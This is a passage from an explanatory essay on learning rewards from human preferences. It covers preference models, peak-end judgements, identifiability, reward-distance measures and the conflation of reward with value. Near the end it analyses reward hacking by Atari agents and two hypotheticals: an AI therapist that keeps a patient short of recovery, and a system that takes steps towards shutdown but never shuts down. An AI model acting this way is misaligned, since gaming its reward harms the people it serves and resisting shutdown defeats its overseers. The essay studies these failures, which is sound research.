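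The simplest intervention only reworded the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended model, first in the control group and then in the influenced group.

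| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the partial return or regret of each piece of behaviour moved their judgements towards that measure, as did training them on the same task. Training for a new task and rewording the question moved people towards partial return but not regret. One explanation is that people already judged partly by regret, which left less room for improvement.

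Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect fatigue. On seven-point scales, people who had learned the regret rule before moving to the spaceship reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned the partial return rule (2.4 against 1.2) and less skill at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0). Yet they agreed with their rule more often (6.6 against 4.8). People seem to find regret more sensible than partial return but harder to calculate.

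After training on the delivery task, people followed the partial return preference model much more closely, but rewards learned from their choices with that model still often led to poor driving. The pairs of segments came mostly from random moves, and too few showed one segment ending early. Adding 50 such pairs, labelled by a simulated teacher, improved the results.

A last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one was a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with the regret model from 65.9% to 61.2%. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour the change in expected return model, but it raised agreement with that model only from 67.8% to 69.4%. Neither change was statistically significant. The control group's preferences matched both models about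 equally well, so it remains unclear whether people give an agent credit for luck.

The training and wording experiments were small, and their significance tests treated each answer as a separate observation even though each person gave about 50. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Exclusions also differed between groups. On the delivery task, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret.

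Even so, the results are relevant to Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only what happens in the clip. A question with a similar aim raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points, but a third of the choices still went against partial return. Choices also varied with the change in state value under every wording, so instructions of this kind probably reduce the mismatch without removing it.

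### Peaks and endings

Psychologists have studied a similar question about pain and pleasure. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) describe summation over time as an appealingly simple model of how people might judge a whole experience. Under this model, adding a moment of pain to an episode must make it worse.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which 32 students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them found less painful but still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Anyone minimising total pain would have chosen the shorter one. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 people also chose the longer trial.

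On average, participants knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little bearing on their choice. The drop in discomfort at the end mattered more. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a 14-point scale, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly.

An earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe is closer to preference learning, because people judged someone else's experience. They saw a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the first only adds more discomfort to the second. Summing the ratings therefore gives the wrong order (19 and 15), while averaging the worst and last ratings gives the order people chose (6 and 8). Across all the episodes, the worst and last ratings together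 explained 94% of the variation in judgements, and duration added only 3%.

The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory. Patients having a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every minute, and their worst and final ratings predicted how they later judged the procedure. Its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect on those later judgements. The doctors and nurses who watched showed the same pattern when they judged the patients' discomfort. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large peak-end effect that held across the conditions they examined and was stronger than the effect of duration.

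The regret model does not explain the cold-water choice either. Both trials begin with a dry hand and end with the hand out of the water, so their start and end values are the same, and the longer trial has more regret because it contains more pain. An additive model could fit the judgement of 2, 5, 8, 4 by giving a discomfort of 4 a positive score, but it would then also give an hour of steady discomfort at that level a positive total. The 4 improves the episode only because it follows an 8, and a fixed score for each step cannot capture that dependence on history.

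How much this matters for preference learning is less certain. The two clips in a pair usually have the same length, so neglecting duration has little effect on the comparison. Clips of one or two seconds are also easy to remember, and the three-move segments in the delivery study were too short to have much of a peak. The effect seems more likely to matter when people compare long recordings, where one bad moment or a good finish could outweigh everything else.

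Kahneman and colleagues considered the cold-water choice a mistake. They doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep their hand in the water. An agent trained to reproduce such choices exactly could learn to prolong a painful procedure so that it ends gently, even though the person who supplied the labels wanted less pain.

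## What can comparisons of summed rewards fail to reveal?

Even if people did compare partial returns, as the additive model assumes, and answered every possible question any number of times, their answers might not determine the best behaviour, because different rewards can produce the same answers.

Knox and colleagues make this precise with a property called identifiability. Their definition assumes a dataset in which every pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely many times, with labels that follow the assumed preference model. The model is identifiable if, for any task and any segment length, every reward function that fits this dataset as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The learned reward doesn't have to equal the true one, since doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best actions unchanged.

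Whether something is identifiable depends on the information in the labels, not on the reward network or how it is trained. If the labels do not identify it, more labels of the same kind will not help.

### A gamble

An agent can take a safe action for a reward of 0, or it can gamble. The gamble wins half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −10, and the episode then ends. If a win gives a reward of 11, the gamble's expected reward is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent should gamble. If a win gives 9, the expected reward is −0.5, so the agent should take the safe action.

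A judge who always picks the higher partial return prefers a win to the safe action, and the safe action to a loss, whether the reward for a win is 11 or 9. If the true reward is 11, a learner can therefore infer 9, fit every label perfectly, and train an agent that refuses a gamble it should take. Unlike the network in the rickety bridge example, this learner receives the outcome as an input. But the labels show only the order of the rewards, and a decision about risk depends on their relative sizes.

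The example works because no clip contains both a win and a loss. If the agent could gamble twice in one clip, the judge could compare a win followed by a loss with two safe steps. The win and loss would total either 1 or −1, and the judge's choice would reveal which. Skalse and colleagues found that how much error-free comparisons reveal depends on the task. In some tasks, comparisons of segments of every length determine the rewards of all possible transitions up to a common scale. In others, they reveal only the order of those rewards and which are positive, negative or zero.

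Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, assume error-free choices when a language model labels the pairs. Their labeller compares imagined trajectories described by totals, such as how many people were critically ill and how strict a lockdown was. The trajectories in a pair differ in at most two totals, so each answer limits how much of one total can be worth a given amount of the other. Comparisons like these can supply the relative sizes that the gamble's three clips cannot.

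### Random error as a source of information

The usual additive model allows for mistakes, and under its logistic formula, the rate of mistakes shows how close two segments are in value. If a person picks segment 1 with probability $p$, the difference in partial return is $\log(p/(1-p))$. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) includes a short proof that each probability corresponds to only one difference. If a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, these differences determine all their returns relative to one another, up to a scale that depends on how reliable the judge is.

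A judge who makes mistakes can therefore reveal more than one who never does, but collecting the information can take many comparisons. In the gamble, a judge who follows the logistic formula picks the safe action over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the reward for a win is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of answers about the same pair. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the judge would pick the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Even then, it would take about 500 answers for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

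The errors must also follow the assumed curve. Suppose the judge instead answers at random 10% of the time and is otherwise always right, however close the segments are. The judge then prefers a win to the safe action in 95% of comparisons, whether the win pays 11 or 9, and prefers the safe action to a loss just as often. A learner that assumes the logistic curve will conclude that the win and the loss are the same size and that the gamble therefore breaks even. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on infinite data.

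A learner that does not know the curve can still rely on which option people choose more often, but the majority can favour the worse policy. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives an example in which two policies have similar values and a judge who always picks the trajectory with the higher return chooses the worse policy's trajectory more often. The gap in value needed for most choices to favour the better policy depends on the curve.

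Another option is to ask about the risk directly. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over whole trajectories) reveal the relative sizes of returns even if the judge makes no errors. The judge would choose between the safe outcome and a coin toss between the win and the loss. That is harder than choosing the better of two clips, and someone has to work out the odds and present them.

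### Routes longer than a segment

Error-free comparisons can also fail to show which option is better when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building by a direct exit, a single step with reward −2, or by a longer route of two steps with equal rewards. The longer route is better if each of its steps has reward −0.5, for a total of −1, but worse if each has reward −1.5, for a total of −3. A judge who compares one-step clips prefers either step of the longer route to the direct exit in both cases, so the labels do not show which route is better.

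Longer segments do not solve the problem in general. Knox and colleagues show how to build a task with this problem for any fixed segment length, by making the longer route one step longer than a segment. The construction works even if segments can run past the end of an episode.

Comparing whole episodes removes this obstacle, because each total covers an entire route. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories in its simulations for a related reason. Its researchers wanted to label pairs by summed reward without relying on a model of segment preferences that Knox and colleagues had found to be wrong. They acknowledge that long trajectories make it harder to tell which steps deserve the credit.

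Skalse and colleagues found that whole-trajectory comparisons with logistic errors determine the rewards of all reachable transitions, except for potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state. This shaping does not change which policies are best.

### A constant added to every step

Logistic errors let us infer differences between segments, but not the overall level of the rewards. On the three-by-three grid, each move has a reward of −1. If we add 2 to the reward at every step, each move earns 1. The partial return of any two-move segment rises by 4, so the difference between two such segments stays the same. Every predicted preference also stays the same, with or without errors.

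Under the true reward, the agent should reach the goal in four moves, but under the shifted reward it should avoid the goal for as long as it can, because reaching it stops further reward. We cannot tell which reward is right by comparing equal-length clips cut from the middle of episodes.

The problem arises when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. If every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, or if the task never ends and the discount factor is below 1, adding a constant to every step's reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. Suppose grid episodes always last 20 steps and the agent waits at the goal for a reward of 0 per step. The best route returns −4 and wandering returns −20. Adding 2 to every step, including the waiting, changes these to 36 and 20, so going to the goal is still better.

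Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of why researchers commonly force tasks to have a fixed length. But the environment must then keep running after success or failure, and the reward network must learn to score those extra steps. A time limit can also make the best action depend on how much time is left, which the state may not include.

A designer can instead keep episodes of different lengths and include segments that end early. Knox and colleagues took segments that ended an episode and made versions that ended one or two steps sooner, filling the gap with steps in a finished state whose reward is always 0. On the grid, such a pair might compare two moves to the goal and one step in the finished state with three moves. The totals are −2 and −3 under the true reward, so the first segment is preferred with probability 0.73. Under the shifted reward, the totals are 2 and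 3 and the probability is 0.27, so the labels can be used to distinguish the two rewards.

The partial return model needed this repair in the delivery study. It works because the designer has already told the learner that nothing after the end counts. Skalse and colleagues' theorem for trajectory segments relies on similar help, since it lets the judge compare a single step with an empty segment, which shows directly whether the step is better than nothing.

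### The discount factor

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or wait five steps for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth about 5.9 now, so the agent should wait, but with a factor of 0.8 it is worth only about 3.3, so the agent should take the 5. Labels comparing one-step clips can show that 10 is better than 5, but they fit every discount factor equally well because discounting has no effect on the total of a single step.

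Comparisons of longer segments can reveal the discount factor if people discount within a clip and the preference formula allows for it, but the standard formula does not. The designer therefore has to choose a factor for training the agent, and a poor choice can change which policy is best even when every step reward is correct. Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the right factor.

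### Why preferences based on regret avoid these problems

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof depends on the fact that only optimal segments have zero regret:

1. Preferences based on regret rank segments, and those with zero regret come first.
2. The dataset contains every possible segment, so the top group contains every optimal action in every state.
3. The optimal policies are exactly those that use only these actions.
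4. Any reward that reproduces the preferences has the same top group, and therefore the same optimal policies.

The proof needs only a judge who favours the clip with lower regret more than half the time and is indifferent when regrets are equal, so it holds even if the judge makes no errors. In the gamble, such a judge prefers gambling to playing safe if a win is worth 11, even when the clip shows a loss, and prefers playing safe if a win is worth 9. This result requires the general form of regret, because the deterministic form ranks the three clips in the same order as partial return.

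On the grid, adding 2 to the reward for each move makes walking to the goal a mistake, so the preferences change. Regret also depends on the discount factor, even in a one-step clip, because it includes the value of what comes later.

The cost is that the labels reveal the best policies only because the judge has, in effect, already solved the task.

They may also reveal less about the reward itself. Suppose a win pays either 11 or 20. Gambling is right in both cases, so an error-free judge who goes by regret gives the same answers in both. If the chance of winning then falls to 0.4, the gamble is worth −1.6 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the labels do not show whether the agent should still take it. If the judge made logistic errors, the labels would reveal the gamble's average value at the old odds, but not how much of it comes from the win and how much from the loss.

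As in the bridge example, comparisons of partial returns give separate information about the two outcomes. With logistic errors, that is enough to work out the right choice whatever the probabilities of the outcomes. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) repeats the view that the regret model has better identifiability. That is correct for identifying the best policies in the training environment, but partial return can be more informative when the dynamics change.

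### Measuring whether two rewards are equivalent

The numerical difference between two reward functions does not show whether they have the same best policies. Training an agent on a learned reward and scoring it under the true one is a common test, but it is slow and can miss errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B still goes to A, so it passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's worst outcome.

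Gleave and colleagues count two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential-based shaping, since neither change affects the best policies. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes the shaping from each reward:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $A$ is a random action, and $S$ and $S'$ are independently drawn random states. If shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the reward of a step, it also subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the average reward for leaving $s$. The formula subtracts that average, which cancels the change. The term for $s'$ works the same way, and the last term removes what remains.

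EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and returns the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1. On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward for following a path with one that also penalized falling off a cliff beside it. The two rewards had the same best policy on a dry floor but different ones on a slippery floor, and the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong one of two rewards, even under new dynamics, if the sample covers the transitions that matter.

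EPIC compares rewards by correlation, which ignores any constant added to the reward at every step. That is right for the discounted, never-ending tasks that Gleave and colleagues studied. But in a task that ends at a goal, adding a constant can make an agent avoid the goal, and EPIC could miss this change unless the sample includes steps in the finished state.

Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards in the maze where Fu and colleagues had tested transfer. A reward learned from a simulated teacher's preferences had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward. Agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, and they also did well after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues had less success than Fu and colleagues with the state-only reward learned from demonstrations. Its distance from the true reward was 0.57, and new agents trained on it did badly in both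 mazes.

EPIC's formula uses independent random states, which makes it less reliable for comparing learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis et al., 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. EPIC uses the reward for that transition because it allows for any possible dynamics, but the reward network wasn't trained on anything similar, so its output is likely to be arbitrary.

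Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose next states that could actually follow:

$$C_T(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that could follow $s'$. Shaping still cancels, but the network now scores transitions much closer to those in its training data.

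Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a simulated robot arm. One of their rewards equaled the true reward plus shaping for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones. They made another by fitting a network directly to shaped reward values, and learned a third from a simulated teacher's preferences. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward and the true return of an agent trained on it.

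| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the noisy reward as furthest from the true one, although the two were equally good for training. It also rated the preference-based reward slightly better than the one fitted to reward values, although the preference-based reward was much worse. DARD ranked all three sensibly but rated the last two as close together. The simulated teacher labelled pairs by their true return, so a wrong model of human judgement cannot explain the preference-based reward's poor result.

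DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same, so it lacks EPIC's robustness to new dynamics. A poor transition model can also make its results misleading. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works badly when all the transitions near a given one have almost the same reward, because small errors in the network then dominate the comparison.

DARD can still include impossible transitions. The last term in its formula pairs $S'$ with a state that could follow $s'$, but that state may not be reachable from $S'$ in one step. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-state example in which two rewards agree on every possible transition but the DARD distance between them is nonzero.

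The STARC paper's own distances treat two reward functions as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies the same way in a given environment. They therefore ignore any change that keeps each action's average reward over its possible next states the same, such as switching between the pairs of payments that fit the old bridge. In small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the reward an agent loses by following the wrong function, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

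STARC distances need value functions, however. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that calculating these can take about as much work as the policy training that direct comparison was meant to avoid. They also note that few transitions are usually possible. On a ten-by-ten grid where an agent moves one cell at a time, fewer than 400 transitions are possible, out of at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state. They found that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when a sample contains few of the transitions their formulas need, and they propose a distance with extra averaging terms to reduce the error.

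## What goes wrong when expected future benefit is learned as reward?

The delivery study suggests that people care about where a segment ends as well as what happens in it. A learner that uses the additive model has to fit such choices with step rewards alone, so it can assign reward to states that merely look promising.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the problem with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice alone does not show which. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, good health is Alice's *terminal goal*, something she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an *instrumental goal*, something she wants because of what it leads to, so the assistant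 should look for healthier ice cream.

### How a prospect turns into a payment

Suppose an agent can collect a treasure worth 10 from a room behind a door, but only once. Waiting at the door gives no reward. A judge compares two 25-step clips, one of the agent waiting at the door and one of it waiting in a corridor that leads nowhere. If the judge counts expected future reward, the door clip is worth 10 and the corridor clip 0. The additive model can match this difference only by scoring each step at the door 0.4 higher than each step in the corridor.

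The judge counted the treasure once, but an agent trained on these scores receives 0.4 for every step it waits. After 25 steps, its total reward equals the value of the treasure, and after 1,000 steps the total is 400. If it opens the door and takes the treasure, it stops receiving this reward.

If a score contains the *level* of value, the agent can collect that value again at every step while it waits. A score that contains the *change* in value avoids this problem, because the value stays the same during the wait. A network that scores single states cannot represent the change, because its input does not include the previous state. A network that scores state-action pairs could learn the advantage of each action, and using the advantage as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged if the network learns it exactly.

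### A definition of conflation

Marklund and colleagues call the mixing of reward and value *conflation*. They use rewards on states, in a task that never ends, and rank policies by their average reward per step in the long run. Without a discount, the total future reward could be infinite. They therefore define the value $V^*(s)$ as the expected sum of the amounts by which future rewards exceed $r_*$, the best policy's average reward. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, in every state,

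$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta V^*(s),$$

where $c$ is a positive number, $k$ is any constant, and $\beta$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. If it is 0.1, the learned reward is nine parts true reward and one part value, apart from a change of scale and a constant. Neither of these affects which policy has the highest average.

### What comparisons of single transitions teach

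Ordinary preference learning can produce complete conflation. Marklund and colleagues prove this for a judge who compares bootstrapped returns, the model proposed by Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, and a learner who assumes partial returns. Both clips in a pair start in the same state $s_0$ and show one transition, which leads to $s_1$ in one clip and $s_1'$ in the other. The judge sees this difference between the clips:

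$$\big[r(s_0) + V(s_1)\big] - \big[r(s_0) + V(s_1')\big] = V(s_1) - V(s_1').$$

The additive model scores both states in each clip, so its difference is

$$\big[\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1)\big] - \big[\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1')\big] = \hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1').$$

With unlimited data, the learner matches the judge's choice probabilities exactly. Under the logistic formula, the difference in learned reward between two compared states must then equal the difference in the judge's values for them. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, the learned reward is the judge's value function plus a constant.

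More labels do not help, since the theorem already assumes an unlimited number. The result holds even if the judge's values are inaccurate, because the learner copies whatever values the judge has in mind. But it requires the network to score the last state of each clip. If the network scored only the state the agent was leaving, the two clips would always tie.

### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state task to show how much damage conflation can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it reaches an intermediate state with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise stays put. The intermediate state has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move to the final goal, which has a large reward $M$. After the final goal, it always returns to the common state.

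The best policy is to move whenever possible. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each round takes an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, so its average reward is

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon} = \frac{0.19}{1.02} \approx 0.19.$$

An agent that enters the intermediate state and stays there earns −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

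Now suppose the learned reward is correct in the common state and at the goal, but gives the intermediate state a score of $x$. Staying in the intermediate state earns $x$ per step. Moving whenever possible earns $x + 20$ in every 102 steps. Staying is therefore better under the learned reward when

$$x > \frac{x+20}{102}, \quad\text{or}\quad x > \frac{20}{101} \approx 0.20.$$

The true reward of the intermediate state is −1. Although the goal is worth 20, an error of about 1.2 in this one state's reward is enough to replace the best policy with the worst.

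The agent can spend less than 1% of its time at the goal, so a reward of 20 there adds only about 0.2 to its average reward. It can spend all its time in the intermediate state, so any reward assigned there adds its full value to the average.

For other values of $\epsilon$ and $M$, a round takes $1/\epsilon + 2$ steps on average, and the same calculation gives a threshold of

$$x > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon}.$$

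The fraction $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ grows with $\epsilon$, so the threshold rises as the goal becomes easier to revisit. The table shows this for $M = 20$.

| Chance of leaving the common state ($\epsilon$) | Average steps spent there | Average reward of the intended policy | Score at which the agent stays in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
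| 0.1 | 10 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.75 | 6.67 |

The learned reward has to be badly wrong to make the agent prefer waiting if it can return to the goal quickly, but almost any positive score for waiting is enough if the return takes a thousand steps.

### How much conflation it takes

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the intermediate state's value is 18.6 higher than the common state's, and the goal's is 19.8 higher. The intermediate state is worth nearly as much as the goal because it is only one step away. If the learned reward equals these values, as it would after comparisons of single transitions, staying earns 18.6 per step and moving on earns about 0.4.

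A much weaker mixture has the same effect. With these values, the definition of conflation implies that the agent stays once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.06, or about 0.01 if the goal is worth 2,000. The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalises this to any degree of conflation, however small. A policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

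Longer clips can reduce the conflation of reward with value. Marklund and colleagues note that the learner then recovers a mixture of the two instead of value alone. Suppose a judge compares a clip of the agent waiting in the intermediate state with an equally long clip of it waiting in the common state. The judge counts −1 for each step before the last, then adds the value of 18.6. A two-step clip has a total of 17.6, so the additive model gives each step a score of 8.8. A ten-step clip has a total of 9.6 and a score of 0.96 per step, which is still above the threshold if the other two rewards are correct. In a twenty-step clip, the −19 for waiting slightly outweighs the value of 18.6, and the score falls just below zero.

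The clip length needed depends on how much the goal is worth. If it is worth 200, the same calculation for a 25-step clip gives a score of 6.8, well above the new threshold of about 2.

Discounting also makes the agent less likely to stay, because the goal is one step away and a discount gives less weight to the long wait that follows. A discount factor of 0.99 raises the threshold in the original example from 0.20 to 0.39, and a factor of 0.9 raises it to about 2.2.

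### Where the problem could arise

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

1. Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The paper proves its main theorem only for the three-state example and leaves a general version and experimental tests to future work. It also says its definition is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The two properties are therefore a plausible guide to where trouble may occur, but they don't guarantee that it will.

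One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a therapist has a patient face a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as hand-washing, and then resist the compulsion. The patient may resist for a minute at first and for longer as treatment continues. Suppose the AI therapist learns its reward from people's choices between transcripts of professional therapy sessions. It may learn to assign positive reward to short periods of abstention because they are a step towards recovery. A patient who recovers no longer needs the therapist, so the rewards stop. The AI therapist could then earn more reward by repeating short exercises forever than by curing the patient.

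The failure would depend on what the reward network had learned. If its scores rose with the patient's progress, the highest-scoring policy might be to bring the patient close to recovery and keep them there. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-meaning provider to notice and fix this, but warn that the system might then pursue another instrumental goal that needed its own fix.

The other case is the shutdown of an AI system. A common argument is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Marklund and colleagues describe another route to the same behaviour. Suppose a person's terminal goal is for the system to shut down, and the learned reward is positive for steps towards shutdown. The system could get more reward by continuing to take such steps without ever shutting down. Marklund and colleagues describe this as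 treating self-preservation as an end in itself, although the system would still be staying on to get more reward.

### Rewards that anticipate

Christiano and colleagues gave the first evidence from trained agents in a remark about their simulated robots. With 1,400 labels, agents trained on the learned reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true one. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was perhaps better shaped, because it gave positive scores to behaviour that usually came before high reward.

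Marklund and Van Roy take this as a sign that people's choices depend on anticipated reward. But the 1,400 labels came from a simulated teacher that compared only the reward inside each clip. If the learned reward did reflect future reward, that must have come from how the network assigned credit. For example, a robot usually speeds up before it runs fast. A clip that shows both will often win its comparison, and training on that label raises the scores of the early steps along with the later ones.

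Learning expected future benefit as reward can also help. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it gets little reward to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. Agents trained on the judges' choices did better than agents trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. This fits the conditions above, because another car soon appears to pass and the agent gains little by putting off success.

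### Stuck at the top of a ladder

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports failures that look much more like the three-state example. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips. Their reward network scored what was on the screen and ignored the agent's actions.

The researchers tested the learned rewards by freezing reward networks from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward network had kept learning from new labels. The new agents' predicted reward rose while their actual game score fell.

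Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained on Montezuma's Revenge, where it has to use a ladder to reach a key needed to complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They attribute this to conflation, because the top of the ladder has high value and the agent can stay there for any length of time, while it cannot return to the goal after completing the level.

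Ibarz and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, so we can estimate how small the error could be. Suppose a one-off reward of $M$ is one step away, nothing follows it, and waiting scores $x$ per step. Waiting forever earns $x/(1-0.99) = 100x$, while moving on earns $x + 0.99M$, so waiting is better if $x$ is more than 1% of $M$. The goal may not have been strictly one-off, though, because the researchers hid the ends of games from the agent and treated play as one continuous episode. Returning to the goal may therefore have been slow instead of impossible, as it is in the three-state example.

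It is less clear that a judge's foresight caused the ladder failure. The frozen reward networks appear to have been trained on simulated labels, because the researchers chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. Those simulated labels were based on the game's reward, so they would not have favored a clip just because the agent was near the key.

Ibarz and colleagues give a different explanation, which is that an agent can exploit mistimed rewards. Their learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short intervals than over long ones. When a clip of the agent climbing the ladder and taking the key is preferred to a clip in which nothing happens, the label also raises the learned reward for being on the ladder. If the original agent nearly always went on to take the key, few clips would show it waiting at the top without success, and the new agent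 could exploit this gap in the training data.

Some runs also included automatic labels that ranked clips of the expert above clips of an agent that had so far only learned to imitate the expert. These labels can credit any place the expert passes through on the way to a reward, such as a ladder.

The agent still treats a means as an end, but a better model of human judgement might not have prevented this. Feedback during training did help. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the learned reward only when they froze it. When they kept updating it, the agent's new behaviour soon appeared in clips for comparison, and the labels lowered that behaviour's score.

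In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the network had learned to reward almost catching the suspect, which they distinguish from conflation. The network may reward a near miss simply because it resembles a catch, whether or not it makes a catch more likely. The same could be true of an agent at the top of a ladder, so the behaviour alone does not show which error the network made.

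### When the labels come from people

The runs with human labels give more direct evidence that people reward the means to a goal. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same instruction to judge only what was visible in the clips, but the contractors still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour instead of exploring better.

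In Pong and Breakout, the judges gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring points. Hitting the ball is a means to score, and the agent can do it repeatedly. The reward learned from these choices sometimes made it worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

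These results come from a single run per game, and some of the human labels were wrong. Ibarz and colleagues estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, enough to seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but not in most other games. In one game, Beamrider, agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on simulated ones, probably because the judges had rewarded useful intermediate steps.

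Collecting more labels during training may not correct an error that the judge keeps making. A simulated teacher gives no credit to an agent for waiting on a ladder, so its labels on new clips of the agent waiting will lower the score for waiting. A person who assumes that the agent is about to fetch the key may continue to prefer those clips. That person's new labels will correct the error only if the person notices that the agent never fetches the key and stops expecting it to.

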